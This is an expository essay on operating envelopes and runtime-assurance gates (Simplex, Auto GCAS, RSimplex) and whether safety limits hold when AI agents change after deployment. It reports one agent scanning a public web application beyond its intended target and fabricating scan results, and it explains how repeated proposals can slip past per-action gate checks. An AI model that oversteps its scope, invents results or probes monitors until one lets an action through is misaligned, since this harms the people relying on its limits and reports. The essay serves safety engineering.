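# Can an operating envelope be specified for a system whose capabilities change after deployment?

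## What an operating envelope is and what it assumes

An operating envelope is the set of states, conditions and actions within which someone has shown a system to be safe. For example, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope* (1964) requires a large aeroplane's structure to be strong enough for every combination of airspeed and load factor (lift divided by weight, which a pilot feels as "g") on or inside a boundary on a chart. Because the structure can withstand any manoeuvre inside that boundary, nobody has to predict which ones the pilot will choose.

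The chart applies to only one aircraft in one condition. Touring Machine Company's *Vg Diagram* reproduces a passage from the US pilots' handbook, which says that each aircraft has its own diagram, "valid at a certain weight and altitude". Flying's *Why VA Usually Is Too Fast* warns pilots that the published speed for rough air typically holds only at maximum take-off weight, and that they should fly slower as they burn fuel. At a given speed the wings can produce only so much lift before they stall, and the same lift jolts a light aircraft harder than a heavy one. The aircraft's weight changes after engineers draw the chart, but a formula predicts the effect. The safe speed varies with the square root of the weight, so an aircraft 20% below its maximum weight should fly about 11% slower.

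No such formula exists for AI agents, systems in which an AI model works towards a goal by choosing its own steps and using software tools. Suppose a bank approves an agent in January to sort invoices, within limits that its testers have checked. By July the bank has moved to a newer model, connected a payments tool and rewritten the instructions, and the agent can do things that nobody tested. Such changes are ordinary. Baheri and Wei (2026) point out in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* that operators replace the model behind an agent within months, so any safety argument tied to a particular model is out of date almost as soon as it is made. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, the AI developer Anthropic similarly observes of its own releases that a single generation of model can noticeably shift what agents are able to do. Whether limits specified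 for the January agent can still hold for the July one depends on what the limits were based on.

### The constraint set and the safe set

Control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots and cruise control, has the most exact account of what goes into a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on runtime assurance, sets out this account. Runtime assurance means keeping a system safe during operation without verifying the part that normally makes the decisions.

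The state, x, is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car. The admissible inputs, U, are the commands that the hardware can physically carry out, such as any thrust up to the engine's maximum. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes in response to each input, u, written ẋ = F(x, u) in continuous time or x⁺ = F(x, u) in discrete steps. The controller is whatever picks the input, and may be a person, an autopilot or a neural network.

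Each safety rule is written as an inequality φ(x) ≥ 0, where x is the system's state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation at the same altitude that must stay at least 30 metres apart, so φ is the distance between them minus 30. The constraint set is all the states that satisfy every rule. Two aircraft 31 metres apart are in this set, but if the rear one is closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time, no controller can keep them in it.

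A safe set is a part of the constraint set that is forward invariant, meaning that if the state is in the set at some time t₀, it is in the set at every later time. A system that starts in the safe set therefore never violates the constraints, because every state in the set satisfies them.

The safe set is usually smaller than the constraint set because inputs have limited force and take time to work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer avoid the wall. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) make the same distinction in *The Safety Filter* with a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

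A safe set is defined for a system together with a particular controller, so the same car has a different safe set with a sleepy driver than with an alert one. Hobbs and colleagues call the upper limit on these sets the viability kernel, which is the largest set of states from which at least one admissible controller could satisfy the rules indefinitely. It depends on the rules, the dynamics and the inputs, but not on which controller is used.

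An operating envelope has to be large enough for the system to do its job, and this is usually harder than finding some safe set. A robot that never moves will never bump into anything, but Hsu and colleagues point out that customers may not accept it. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge into moderately busy traffic. The need for a larger envelope pushes engineers towards the true limit of safe operation, where errors in their assumptions matter most.

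### A car and a wall

A car heading straight for a wall at speed v, braking at a constant rate a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 8 m/s every second, it needs 400/16 = 25 metres. With brakes that slow it by only 4 m/s every second, it needs 400/8 = 50 metres.

The constraint set for both cars is every state in which the car has not hit the wall. The safe set consists of the states in which the remaining distance d is at least v²/(2a), so the highest safe speed at distance d is √(2ad). Hobbs and colleagues derive the same curve for a spacecraft approaching an object, with a = 1.

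| Distance to the wall | Highest safe speed, braking at 8 m/s² | Highest safe speed, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 12.6 m/s | 8.9 m/s |
| 25 m | 20.0 m/s | 14.1 m/s |
| 50 m | 28.3 m/s | 20.0 m/s |
| 100 m | 40.0 m/s | 28.3 m/s |

Suppose an inspector tests the first car and puts up a sign 25 metres from the wall with a limit of 20 m/s, which is exactly right for that car. The driver of the second car obeys the sign, brakes as hard as the car allows, and hits the wall at about 14 m/s, or 50 km/h. The road and the wall haven't changed, but the safe speed also depends on the car, and nothing on the sign identifies the car it was set for.

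Some changes to the car do no harm. Better brakes make the sign stricter than necessary. A stronger engine doesn't move the curve, because only braking enters the formula, but this assumes that someone or something brakes in time.

### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent has parts that correspond to the car and its driver. The model's weights are the numbers produced by training that determine how it responds to text. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that supplies prompts and memory, passes the model's requests to tools, feeds the results back and repeats the loop. Tools include browsers, command lines and email accounts. Permissions determine which files and accounts the tools can reach and which actions they can take. In control terms, the model and its scaffold are the controller, and the tools and permissions are the actuators, through which the controller's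 choices take effect.

An agent includes the scaffold around the model as well as the model's weights. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, argues that testers should assess the two as a pair, and cites an early demonstration with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, was 48.1% by itself and 95.1% inside an iterative loop, so a test of the model alone would have missed about half of what the agent could do.

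Several engineers have proposed operating envelopes for agents, modeled on those used in aviation. Andrew Buchanan, a security architect at Lloyds Banking Group, came to the idea through an experiment at home. He was running a private copy of Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable web application for security training. He gave an agent a few scanning tools and asked it to map the application's weak points. His instructions didn't specify which copy he meant, and the agent scanned the public one on the internet instead of his. Buchanan then restricted the agent to addresses on his own network, and he compares such limits to a flight envelope.

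Drones usually have an envelope that limits their position and movement. For search-and-rescue drones that use language models, *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (2025) adds a second envelope that limits their decisions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that the first safety claim for a military agent could be a bounded envelope for its mission and behaviour, which testers would have to specify.

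### Operational design domains and permission lists

People use the word "envelope" loosely, and two neighbouring ideas often go under the same name.

One kind of operating envelope is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system may be used. The term comes from automated driving. The standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Regulators use the concept too. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site on vehicle regulation, describes the draft guidance, which covers design domains among other subjects.

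A car doing 20 m/s on a dry road in daylight, ten metres from a wall, can be well inside its design domain even though it will hit the wall. The domain sets the conditions under which the calculation of the safe set holds. For example, an engineer may use a braking deceleration of 8 m/s² in the formula because the domain is restricted to dry roads. Hsu and colleagues take the same view. They answer the complaint that safety engineers promise absolute safety by saying that a guarantee covers only a stated class of failures under stated conditions.

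Categories like weather and road type are of little use for describing where an office assistant may work. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes a new set of categories for AI in general, and argues that most audits of algorithms test general properties and ignore the conditions of use. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) finds that experts have more trouble defining a domain by hand as systems get more complex, and proposes using operating data instead.

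*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds authorisation and social rules to the physical conditions. In its example, a caregiver sends a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so it is outside the domain and the robot must skip it. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but inside the domain, as long as the robot keeps below a certain speed. The paper specifies separately how much autonomy the robot has, which tools it may use and how long it may run before a checkpoint. The system also checks separately whether the robot's movements are physically safe, which it can do only while the robot is moving.

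The other related concept is the permission list, which names the actions an agent may take. This is the kind of limit that users of AI products encounter. Anthropic lets them mark each action of its model Claude as always allowed, allowed with approval, or blocked. Such a list is easy to write and enforce, but it ignores the state in which an action is taken, and the same action can be harmless in one state and ruinous in another.

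*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) and the survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) both point out that individually plausible steps can add up to an unsafe sequence. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), which describes a language-model agent's state, actions and dynamics in control terms, gives an example in which a shopping assistant must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. Suppose that cost is $1,500 and the balance is $2,000, but yesterday the assistant placed a $600 order that it cannot cancel and the bank has not yet taken the money. Buying things is on the permission list and the current balance is in the constraint set, but unless money comes in first, the payment will reduce the balance to $1,400 and break the rule.

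*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "Agent Operational Envelope" with five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties that must always hold, regulatory rules, and a level of autonomy. For example, an agent that checks for money laundering may flag a transaction or file a report on it, but it may not approve a loan, and it must never tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report. A run of the agent complies if every step satisfies all the conditions.

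This is still a constraint set by Hobbs and colleagues' definitions. It sorts steps into compliant and non-compliant, but it contains no dynamics, so it gives no assurance that an agent now in compliance can stay compliant. Tuan and Sanyal rely on simulated test scenarios for that assurance, and issue a certificate that applies to one specific version of the agent.

### What engineers must know to draw an envelope

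Engineers can derive a safe set from a constraint set only if they know the dynamics, the available inputs and the quality of observation. They don't need to know how the controller works if a checked gate can block its commands and a simple fallback can take over.

In the car example, the dynamics were the braking rate. Hobbs and colleagues say that real systems rarely if ever follow their models precisely, and that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the difference is significant. The usual remedy is to add a disturbance of bounded size to the model and require that the system stay in the safe set under any disturbance within that bound. This allows for wind, worn parts and modelling errors, but makes the envelope smaller. Hsu and colleagues mention an extreme "agnostic" model in which the disturbance alone picks the next state and may pick any state. That model is never wrong,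 but it leaves no state safe, since a crash could follow from anywhere. So some bound on how the world responds has to come from outside the mathematics, and a change in the dynamics can make that bound wrong.

For software agents, Baheri and Wei explicitly assume, among other things, that the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model took it, as a file system does when told to delete a file. They exclude environments that adapt to the agent's identity. The assumption seems safe for a file system but much less so for an environment that includes people, who may well treat a more persuasive agent differently.

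Adding available inputs can improve or worsen a safety assessment, depending on whether it assumes the best controller or the worst. The viability kernel contains the states from which some controller could keep the rules, so extra brakes can enlarge it but cannot shrink it. But nobody has verified that an agent will use its options well. Baheri and Wei therefore calculate the risk of irreversible harm under the worst controller that picks only permitted actions. Allowing a new action can raise that risk or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. The calculation does not cover tools that were missing from their catalogue when they did it.

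Observation matters because a limit on the state doesn't help anyone who misjudges the state. If the driver at 20 m/s notices the wall half a second late, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes come on, so it needs 35 metres to stop instead of 25. Hsu and colleagues describe methods for cases where sensors are noisy or something blocks the view. These methods track every state consistent with the measurements, and the safety rule must hold for all of those states.

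Agents receive their observations as text and pass on text. When Buchanan's agent could not complete some of its scans, it made up plausible results. He then required each tool's raw output to appear next to the agent's conclusions. Before that, anyone who checked a limit against the agent's own account of the network might have been relying on invented data.

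## Simplex: a limit that survives a change of controller

The Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s, keeps a safety limit valid while the system's controller changes. It places a gate between the controller and the machinery, and a simple fallback takes over when the gate refuses an input.

The difficulty of upgrading factory software was one reason for developing Simplex. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a research department that had found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality. The software change was small, but the technician who wrote the original code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had shut down the process and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager rejected the improvement, and the plant never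 adopted it.

The standard protection against computer failure made upgrades harder still. Engineers ran the same software on several computers and used the majority output. With three computers, upgrading one achieved nothing because the other two outvoted it, while upgrading two gave any new bug a majority. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. In their alternative, one computer controls the plant and the other two check only that the plant stays within its rules. The computers no longer have to agree on each output, so an improved controller can run on just one of them. If that controller breaks the rules, the other computers remove it within two sampling periods.

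Simplex also allows engineers to swap controllers without stopping the plant. The new controller first runs alongside the old one on live data, while the system monitors its output without using it. Once that output has settled, the system switches to the new controller. In one demonstration, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while members of the audience rewrote its control software and inserted any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but couldn't make it worse.

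*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents Simplex as a way to upgrade a system while it is running, and applies it to a deposition process used in making semiconductors. Simplex's designers assumed that the controller would change after deployment and that some new versions would be faulty.

### How the gate decides

Hobbs and colleagues give the gate's procedure as a short algorithm. The algorithm uses a safe set that the fallback can keep the system inside.

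1. The controller proposes an input.
2. The gate uses the dynamics to predict the state that this input would produce by the next check.
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the gate passes the input on.
4. If it isn't, the gate runs the fallback instead.

Suppose the system starts in the safe set. If the gate passes the input, the next state is also in the safe set, because the gate has checked that. If the gate rejects the input, the fallback takes over while the system is in the safe set and keeps it there. Either way, the system is in the safe set at the next check, where the same reasoning applies.

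The argument holds whether the controller is excellent, broken, or picks inputs at random. For this reason, Hobbs and colleagues say, engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the controller, and verification doesn't get harder as the controller gets more complex. They still want some confidence in the controller itself. They also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would do the job, because the gate and fallback add cost and more parts that can fail.

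One of their examples is the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders can run their own code on a swarm of small wheeled robots. Checking every submission would take the operators too long, so they treat the code as a black box and filter the robots' commands. The filter is closely related to Simplex, but it changes each command as little as possible to prevent collisions instead of switching to a fallback.

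Finding the safe set is usually the hard part. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Lui Sha's 2001 article of the same name, describes one method. Engineers represent the plant's operating limits as a flat-sided region, then calculate the largest ellipsoid inside it that the system will never leave under the fallback controller. For a chemical process without a precise model, they may have to find the region by experiment.

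For complicated systems, that calculation may be impossible or may yield a needlessly small set. The gate can instead simulate the fallback at every check, starting from the predicted next state, to test whether the fallback brings the system to a state known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aeroplane.

Engineers don't always have to verify the fallback in advance either. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) drops that requirement and relies on checks during operation. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the fallback in such a scheme can propose a route to safety, and the gate checks it before letting the controller continue. If the fallback later fails to find a new route, the system follows the last one that passed.

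### The switching distance

The car from the earlier example, which brakes at 8 m/s², now has an unverified controller that can also accelerate it at up to 3 m/s². The fallback is full braking, and the gate checks the car every half second. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 metres to stop, but the gate must trigger braking when the wall is still more than 25 metres away, because the car will keep moving, and may speed up, before the next check.

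In the worst case the controller accelerates as hard as it can for the whole half second:

- The speed rises to 20 + 3 × 0.5 = 21.5 m/s.
- The car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 metres.
- Stopping from 21.5 m/s then takes 21.5²/(2 × 8) = 28.9 metres.

The total is 39.3 metres. If the wall is closer than that at a check, the gate must brake. Otherwise, the gate can let the controller command anything for the next half second, because the car will still have room to stop even after full acceleration.

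This rule uses only the car's position and speed. A gate that also uses the proposed input, and holds the car to that input until the next check, can sometimes wait longer before intervening.

| Input for the next half second | Speed at the next check | Distance covered | Distance then needed to stop | Wall must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full acceleration | 21.5 m/s | 10.4 m | 28.9 m | 39.3 m |
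| Constant speed | 20.0 m/s | 10.0 m | 25.0 m | 35.0 m |
| Full braking | 16.0 m/s | 9.0 m | 16.0 m | 25.0 m |

At 37 metres, for example, this gate could let the car hold its speed but would block full acceleration. A filter like the Robotarium's would reduce the acceleration to about 1.4 m/s² instead of braking.

The calculation depends on the engine and on how often the gate checks, but not on the controller's software or purpose. With an engine that can accelerate the car at 6 m/s², the switching distance rises to 43.8 metres. A gate still set to 39.3 metres could let that car hit the wall at about 8.5 m/s. The braking curve is the same, but the car travels farther before the gate acts. Checking every tenth of a second would cut the switching distance for the original engine to 27.8 metres.

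### Why the fallback should be simple

In a 2001 article, Sha argues that a safety-critical system needs a simple, reliable core more than it needs several different versions of its software. According to Foo, the argument starts from three postulates: complexity causes bugs, some bugs are harder to remove than others, and budgets are finite. Sha turns them into a formula for the probability that a program of complexity C, written with effort E, runs for time t without failure: e^(−kCt/E), where k is a constant.

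As a made-up example, if C, k and t are all 1 and a team has 10 units of effort, a single program has a reliability of e^(−0.1), or about 90%. If the team splits into three groups that each write their own version, the reliability of each version falls to 74%. Even if the versions fail independently, a majority vote among them is right only 83% of the time, so the system is less reliable than the single program.

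With a perfect check on the answers, one correct version out of three is enough, and reliability rises to 98%. The team can do better by writing only two versions and making one simple. If it spends half its effort on a version a tenth as complex, both will fail only about 0.4% of the time. These figures assume a perfect check and independent failures, and Foo notes that Sha considers both hard to achieve in practice.

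*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast one rearrange the list through a small verified component that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. The component then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting. The system gives a correct answer whichever fast program is used, and Sha points out that even a person could take the fast program's place.

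A University of Illinois lecture presents this as an exam question. A student will get an A for a fast and correct program, a B for a slow and correct one, and an F for an incorrect one. He can write the slow program reliably but has only a 50% chance of getting the fast one right. If he submits both, with a check that chooses between them, he gets at least a B.

Control is harder than sorting because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to have the gate check only whether the fallback could still recover after the command, and allow the command if so. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. When the main controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

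A better main controller can use the envelope more efficiently but can't make it larger, because the fallback sets the envelope's boundary. To enlarge it, engineers have to improve the fallback and verify the new version. They must also make sure that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the gate or the fallback, and that the fallback always runs on time.

### Auto GCAS

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. Hobbs and colleagues write that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up at the moment of the third call. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above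 the ground.

Auto GCAS is a Simplex system in which a person is the unverified controller. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. If that path comes within a buffer of the mapped terrain, the system starts the manoeuvre, and it ends the manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground. The prediction doesn't depend on who is flying, so the same limit protects students and instructors.

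Recovering too early is also a problem. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. The designers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

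The designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues credit this ordering, and the off switch in particular, with persuading pilots to accept the system.

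The US Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week. Israel's F-16s will soon have it too, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

The off switch makes sense for pilots because they almost never intend to hit the ground, but it means the protection works only if the controller leaves it on. If nobody can vouch for the controller, it shouldn't be able to turn off its own gate.

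### A guarantee that covers every controller

The basic Simplex argument assumes that the controller makes one proposal per check and that the gate knows the true state. Neither assumption is safe for newer controllers such as language-model planners, which may produce many proposals and try again after a refusal. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly what a gate must do for its guarantee to hold with any controller (a "generator" in the paper's terms).

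An action is viable if it follows the rules and leaves the fallback able to take over. Before each decision, the gate uses its observations to compute a certified set, which lists or describes every action it will accept. The gate makes an error if this set contains any action that isn't viable, even if the controller doesn't propose it.

The guarantee also needs a no-bypass rule. The system carries out the controller's proposal if it is in the certified set, and otherwise the fallback takes over. The controller must have no other route to the actuators, and nothing unverified that it supplies may enlarge the certified set. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that skips its check when the controller reports high confidence. A hostile controller could bypass that gate by always reporting high confidence. A gate can safely use the controller's suggestions to narrow the certified set,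 because removing actions can't make the remaining ones unsafe.

Theorem 1 has two parts. The first says that, in the worst case over all controllers, the probability of carrying out an unviable proposal at a given step equals the probability of a gate error at that step. The proof takes two steps:

- Under the no-bypass rule, the system carries out a proposal only if it is in the certified set. If that proposal is unviable, the set contained an unviable action, so the gate made an error. The probability of carrying out an unviable proposal therefore can't exceed the probability of a gate error.
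- Now imagine a controller that knows the true state and can see the certified set. Whenever the set contains an unviable action, this controller proposes it. It succeeds every time the gate makes an error, so the two probabilities are equal.

The second part covers a whole run. Let α₁, α₂ and so on be upper limits on the probability of a gate error at each decision. Let η (eta) be the probability that the safety case made at design time is itself wrong, for instance because the fallback doesn't always work. The theorem says that

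probability of breaking the rules ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η,

where T is the number of decisions. If the gate never makes an error and the safety case holds, every step is either a viable action or a sound use of the fallback, so the system keeps the rules. It can break them only if at least one of those things goes wrong, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities.

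The bound doesn't depend on any property of the controller, so it stays the same if someone replaces the controller mid-run, even with a hostile one. Wan and colleagues conclude that engineers can retrain, fine-tune or replace the controller without a new safety argument, as long as they don't change the gate's state estimate, its computation of the certified set, or the fallback. A poor controller will still perform badly, because the gate will reject more of its proposals and the fallback will run more often.

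This bound grows with the length of the run. With a gate error of one in a million per decision and an η of one in 10,000, the bound is 0.0011 for 1,000 decisions. For a million decisions it is above 1, which guarantees nothing. Wan and colleagues recommend using statistics only in the state estimate. As in the earlier methods for noisy sensors, the gate tracks a set of possible states and uses a deterministic calculation to certify only actions that are viable in all of them. The bound then becomes Γ + η, where Γ (gamma) is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the estimated set during the run.

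That estimate has to hold for every controller too, but some methods calibrate it on records of the system running under only one. A new controller may take the system into situations that the records don't cover, and Wan and colleagues warn that the calibration doesn't by itself carry over. Engineers who replace the controller may therefore invalidate the gate without changing its code.

Classical Simplex is the special case of the theorem in which the gate sees the true state, gets one proposal per check and applies a fixed rule, so only η remains. The theorem assumes a single gate on the path to the actuators; several gates on separate channels would require new probability calculations. It also provides no method for determining which actions are viable, which depends on the dynamics. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends Simplex to some physical failures.

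### Why testing each proposal fails under retries

Many gates test proposals one at a time, such as by simulating each action or scoring it with a trained model. Suppose such a test wrongly accepts an unviable action 5% of the time. That 5% is the risk of only a single try.

Wan and colleagues consider a controller whose proposals are all unviable. It submits them one after another, and the system carries out the first to pass. If the tests err independently, the gate refuses all of k proposals with probability 0.95 to the power k, so the probability that a bad one gets through is

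1 − 0.95^k.

This comes to 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50. The controller only has to keep trying different things, as many modern controllers normally do. It doesn't have to be hostile or know anything about the gate.

The 5% figure can therefore mislead when the controller changes, even if the gate stays the same. Suppose engineers approve the gate with a controller that makes one proposal per decision, then install a faster one that makes up to 50. In this example, the risk per decision rises from 5% to 92%.

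The worst case, worse than independent errors, is that no two tests ever err on the same occasion. Their error probabilities then add up, and 20 tries are enough to make a failure certain. At the other extreme, if the tests all err together, retrying makes no difference. Engineers who don't know how the errors are related have to plan for the worst case.

The remedy is to limit the chance of any error in the whole certified set. If there are only 50 possible actions, the gate can test each with an error rate of 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any error among them to at most 5%. Retries don't raise that chance, because the gate fixes the set before it sees a proposal. An agent that writes its own commands has no fixed list of actions to test one by one, so its gate needs a rule that defines the whole set at once.

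### What the gate cannot see

Even a perfectly designed gate can't always be both safe and useful if it can't distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. Wan and colleagues quantify this trade-off in Theorem 2.

Imagine a car approaching a parked lorry that may hide a pedestrian. Driving on at full speed is safe if nobody is there and unsafe if somebody is. The theorem uses three quantities:

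- The gate error α (alpha) is the probability, when a pedestrian is there, that the certified set contains an unsafe action.
- The refusal rate β (beta) is the probability, when nobody is there, that the gate refuses to let the car drive on.
- The distinguishability δ (delta) measures how much the gate's evidence differs between the two situations. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both, and 1 if the evidence always reveals which is which. More exactly, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that any given observation, or set of observations, has in the two situations.

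By the theorem, α + β + δ ≥ 1. With a distinguishability of 0.3 and a gate error of 0.01, the refusal rate must be at least 1 − 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.69, so the gate must stop the car at least 69% of the time when the road is clear.

When a pedestrian is there, letting the car drive on is an error, so the gate does this with probability at most α. The gate's decision depends only on its evidence, so removing the pedestrian can change this probability by at most δ. When nobody is there, the gate therefore lets the car drive on with probability at most α + δ. By definition this probability is 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

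A gate can reach this limit. Suppose a sensor shows a green light 31% of the time when the road is clear and 1% of the time when a pedestrian is there, and gives no other information. The distinguishability is 0.30. A gate that lets the car drive on only when the light is green has an error rate of 1% and refuses 69% of the time on a clear road. No other gate using this sensor could refuse less often without making more errors. To lower the refusal rate to 5% with the same error rate, engineers would need a sensor with a distinguishability of at least 0.94.

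Taking more readings can help only if the two situations produce different evidence. If a lorry blocks the sensor completely, no number of readings will show whether someone is behind it.

The theorem doesn't rule out safe operation in such cases. Engineers can remove the danger in advance, for example by fencing off the road. The gate can restrict the car to actions that are safe either way, such as driving slowly enough to stop if someone steps out. If no such action exists, the fallback takes over. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Crenshaw (2008) used the fallback this way for laboratory cars that had been colliding. Her new vision system gave a confidence level for each car's location, and cars stopped when it was too low.

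Installing a more capable controller doesn't loosen the limit, because the limit depends on the gate's evidence. The new controller might notice a shadow under the lorry that the gate's sensors miss. The gate could safely act on the controller's warning that someone is there, since this would only remove actions from the certified set. But it couldn't safely act on the controller's assurance that the road is clear unless someone had verified that such assurances were reliable.

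## When the dynamics themselves change

Simplex lets engineers replace the controller because the gate relies on a model of the dynamics and not on the controller. If the real dynamics change, the gate can approve a dangerous input even though every part of it works as designed.

The gate in the earlier example brakes once the wall is closer than 39.3 metres, a distance based on a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s². If the car is given a new engine that can accelerate it at 10 m/s², it can reach 25 m/s before the next check. The same calculation then gives a switching distance of 50.3 metres, but the gate still brakes only below 39.3 metres. At a check 40 metres from the wall, it allows full acceleration. Half a second later the car is travelling at 25 m/s with less than 29 metres left, and even with full braking it hits the wall at about 13 m/s, or 46 km/h. The only fault is that the gate's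 prediction still uses the old limit of 3 m/s². The sensors are accurate, the brakes are as strong as before and the gate's code is correct.

The simplest solution is to set the gate for the strongest engine anyone might fit. A gate set to 50.3 metres is safe with any engine up to 10 m/s², although it makes a car with the original engine brake 11 metres earlier than necessary. This works only if engineers know the upper limit in advance and can accept the lost space. Otherwise, they have to measure the dynamics while the system is running.

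### RSimplex

RSimplex (Robust Simplex) is a version of Simplex for systems whose software and hardware may fail at the same time. Wang and colleagues keep the unverified controller and the gate, add a monitor that estimates how far the dynamics have changed, and design a fallback that can tolerate the change.

They write the dynamics as

ẋ = Ax + Bu + f(x, t).

The known matrices A and B describe how the state evolves by itself and how the inputs affect it. The function f is whatever the known part leaves out. It is small in a healthy system, and a physical failure replaces it with a larger one. Engineers know only a limit on the size of f.

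The monitor has access to the state and the input, so it can compute f as the difference between the observed change in the state and the change predicted using A and B. It passes this difference through a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variations and removes fast ones. Wang and colleagues prove that the monitor's output equals the filtered f exactly, whatever inputs the controller sends. A faulty controller therefore can't distort the measurement.

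Either of two rules can trigger the switch to the fallback:

- The monitor rule applies when the monitor's output exceeds the most that a healthy system's f could produce.
- The envelope rule applies when the state reaches the edge of the safety envelope and is moving outwards.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated aircraft's pitching motion. When they injected a physical failure that roughly tripled f, the monitor rule detected it within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of 5,000 runs. When they made the controller send random commands, the monitor rule didn't react because the dynamics were unchanged, but the envelope rule detected the fault. The monitor rule also missed a physical failure in which f oscillated 150 times a second, because the filter removed most of the oscillation. The envelope rule still protects the system then, but it acts only once the state has drifted to the edge.

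An ordinary fallback would steer as if f were still small. The RSimplex fallback subtracts the monitor's estimate of f from its own command, which cancels most of the change. The remainder can push the state off the path that an ideal system, with no f at all, would follow. Wang and colleagues prove that the deviation is never more than

ε = δ(ρ + b/L)/(1 − δ).

Here ρ is an upper bound on the size of the state on the ideal path, b is the largest value f can have at the system's resting point, and L is the maximum rate at which f can grow as the state moves away from that point. The number δ is L multiplied by a measure of how much of f the fallback does not cancel.

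Engineers calculate an ellipsoid for the ideal system, as in ordinary Simplex, then shrink it by ε to get the safety envelope. If the fallback takes over while the real state is inside the envelope, the state may still leave the envelope but can't leave the original ellipsoid.

Tolerating larger failures requires a smaller envelope. With made-up values of δ = 0.1, ρ = 1 and b/L = 0.5, the margin ε is 0.17. If engineers allow for failures twice as large, L and b both double, δ rises to 0.2, and the margin more than doubles, to 0.38. For large enough failures, the margin covers the whole ellipsoid and no envelope remains. Engineers can recover some space by preparing several fallbacks with different envelopes and switching to one whose envelope contains the current state.

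Wang and colleagues illustrate the design with a pole balanced on a moving cart. The controller pushes the cart and must keep the pole within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of vertical. Damage to the wheels increases their friction, which adds a term to f proportional to the cart's speed. In the simulation the friction jumped after four seconds, and the monitor's output crossed the threshold almost immediately. The fallback took over, the cart and pole wobbled briefly within their limits, and the pole settled upright while the friction was still high.

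### What RSimplex assumes

The proof requires a known limit on f for every failure that might occur. Engineers have to decide in advance how much the worst damage could alter the dynamics, though they don't have to predict which part will break. For the cart, this means choosing the highest friction that damaged wheels could have.

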